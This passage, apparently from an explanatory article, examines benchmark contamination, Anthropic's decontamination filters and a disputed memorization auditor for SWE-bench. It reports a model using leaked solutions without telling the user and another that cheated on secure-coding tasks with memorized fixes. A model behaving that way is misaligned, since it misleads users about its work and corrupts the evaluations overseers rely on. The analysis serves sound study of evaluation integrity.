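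Models can also fail to disclose a source they have just used. In a September 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic left the solutions to coding tasks where the model could find them, for example in an earlier version of the code. The model used a leaked solution 70.1 percent of the time without telling the user. Anthropic measured this rate both across all tasks and only for tasks where the model found the solution, and doesn't make clear which of the two the 70.1 percent refers to. The model could have pointed to the file in this test, which it can't do with a solution remembered from training.

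### What developers check and publish

Most developers have published little that would help outsiders check a model's claim. Only 9 of 30 models passed a 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and the standard was lenient because the researchers did not judge the quality of developers' methods. Four of the 9 had open data, and the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had a published analysis. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because its method was too vague, and the other 20 models had no analysis. The researchers obtained new information about three more models by contacting developers.

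Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the models without an analysis. Anthropic has published more since then, although this says little about the other developers. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three ways of removing test questions from training data:

- **Exact matching** removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- **Approximate matching** compares sequences of 20 tokens and removes a document if more than 40 percent of them overlap with a benchmark.
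- **Canary filtering** removes documents that contain known canary strings, and sometimes related documents too.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers.

These filters can miss copied questions. A page with four exact question-and-answer pairs is below the limit for exact matching, and approximate matching can fail after only a few changes. A 100-token question contains 81 overlapping sequences of 20 tokens, and one changed token in the middle breaks 20 of them. Three well-spaced changes break 60, which leaves an overlap of 26 percent, so the filter would keep a document consisting of that question even though 97 of its 100 tokens are unchanged. Anthropic calls decontamination an imperfect science and asks people who publish benchmarks or models' answers to attach canary strings.

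Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview adds checks on the finished model. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Anthropic turned off the model's search tools and reasoning, and the model still answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly. Some of these answers came with long deductions, so Anthropic also looked at short responses alone, where 15.1 percent were correct. It considers that figure a better upper bound on memorization. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, because many of the images were in the training data and it could not easily write equivalent new questions.

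The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on contamination. For a set of mathematics problems based on papers from June 2026, Anthropic says that the training data may include some of the papers' abstracts and that it has not checked.

### The dispute over Anthropic's memorization auditor

Anthropic's most detailed check is a Claude-based auditor that estimates how likely it is that each SWE-bench patch was memorized. The second check is a rule-based search for comments copied from the reference patch. Anthropic rescored the models at every possible probability cutoff, each time excluding the problems that the auditor rated above the cutoff.

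Claude Mythos Preview kept a large lead over Claude Opus 4.6 at every cutoff. At Anthropic's standard cutoff of 0.7, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points on any of three SWE-bench benchmarks. The full leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

The objection is that the auditor can remove only the memorized solutions it detects. A simulation by the GitHub user kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, models a case where memorization explains the whole improvement. It has 500 imaginary problems, each with a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. The older model solves about 80 percent of them. The newer model solves the same ones, plus half of the rest from memory. The memorization scores of these extra solutions rise by between 0.1 and 0.65. With these settings, a cutoff of 0.7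 would reduce the newer model's lead from 10 points to about 4.5, and the remaining lead would still come entirely from memory.

Trying every cutoff doesn't fully answer this objection. In the simulation, the lead would keep shrinking as the cutoff became stricter, to about 1 point at 0.3, whereas Mythos Preview's lead stayed large, which counts against this simulation. But if an auditor's scores had nothing to do with memorization, the filter would remove problems at random, and the lead would stay about the same at every cutoff. A stable lead could therefore mean that there was little memorization or that the auditor was bad at finding it.

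According to the published figures, the standard cutoff removed at most 15 percent of the problems in any benchmark. If the entire lead came from memorized solutions, the auditor must have missed at least 60 percent of them on SWE-bench Verified and 70 percent on SWE-bench Pro. Missing that many seems unlikely for patches with copied comments or unusual function names, but more plausible for short fixes that a competent programmer might write independently, because the auditor discounts that kind of overlap.

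Anthropic's better argument is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. This is good evidence that the model became more capable, but it doesn't show how much of its SWE-bench score came from memory. As Anthropic added flagged problems back, Mythos Preview's success rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic notes that these results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems.

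Outside evaluators have raised similar concerns. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, but gives memorization as a possible reason. The security company Endor Labs tested a later model, Claude Fable 5, on writing secure code and reported that it cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, nearly always by using fixes memorized from training data.

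The main number missing from the Mythos Preview card is how often the auditor overlooks a memorized patch. Anthropic could estimate it by training one of two otherwise identical models on a random half of a set of new fixes, then asking both models to solve all the problems. Any extra success by the trained model on that half would come from exposure, and Anthropic could count how many of those patches the auditor flagged. It could also ask the trained model which problems it had seen, then check the model's answers and the auditor's flags against the same training records.
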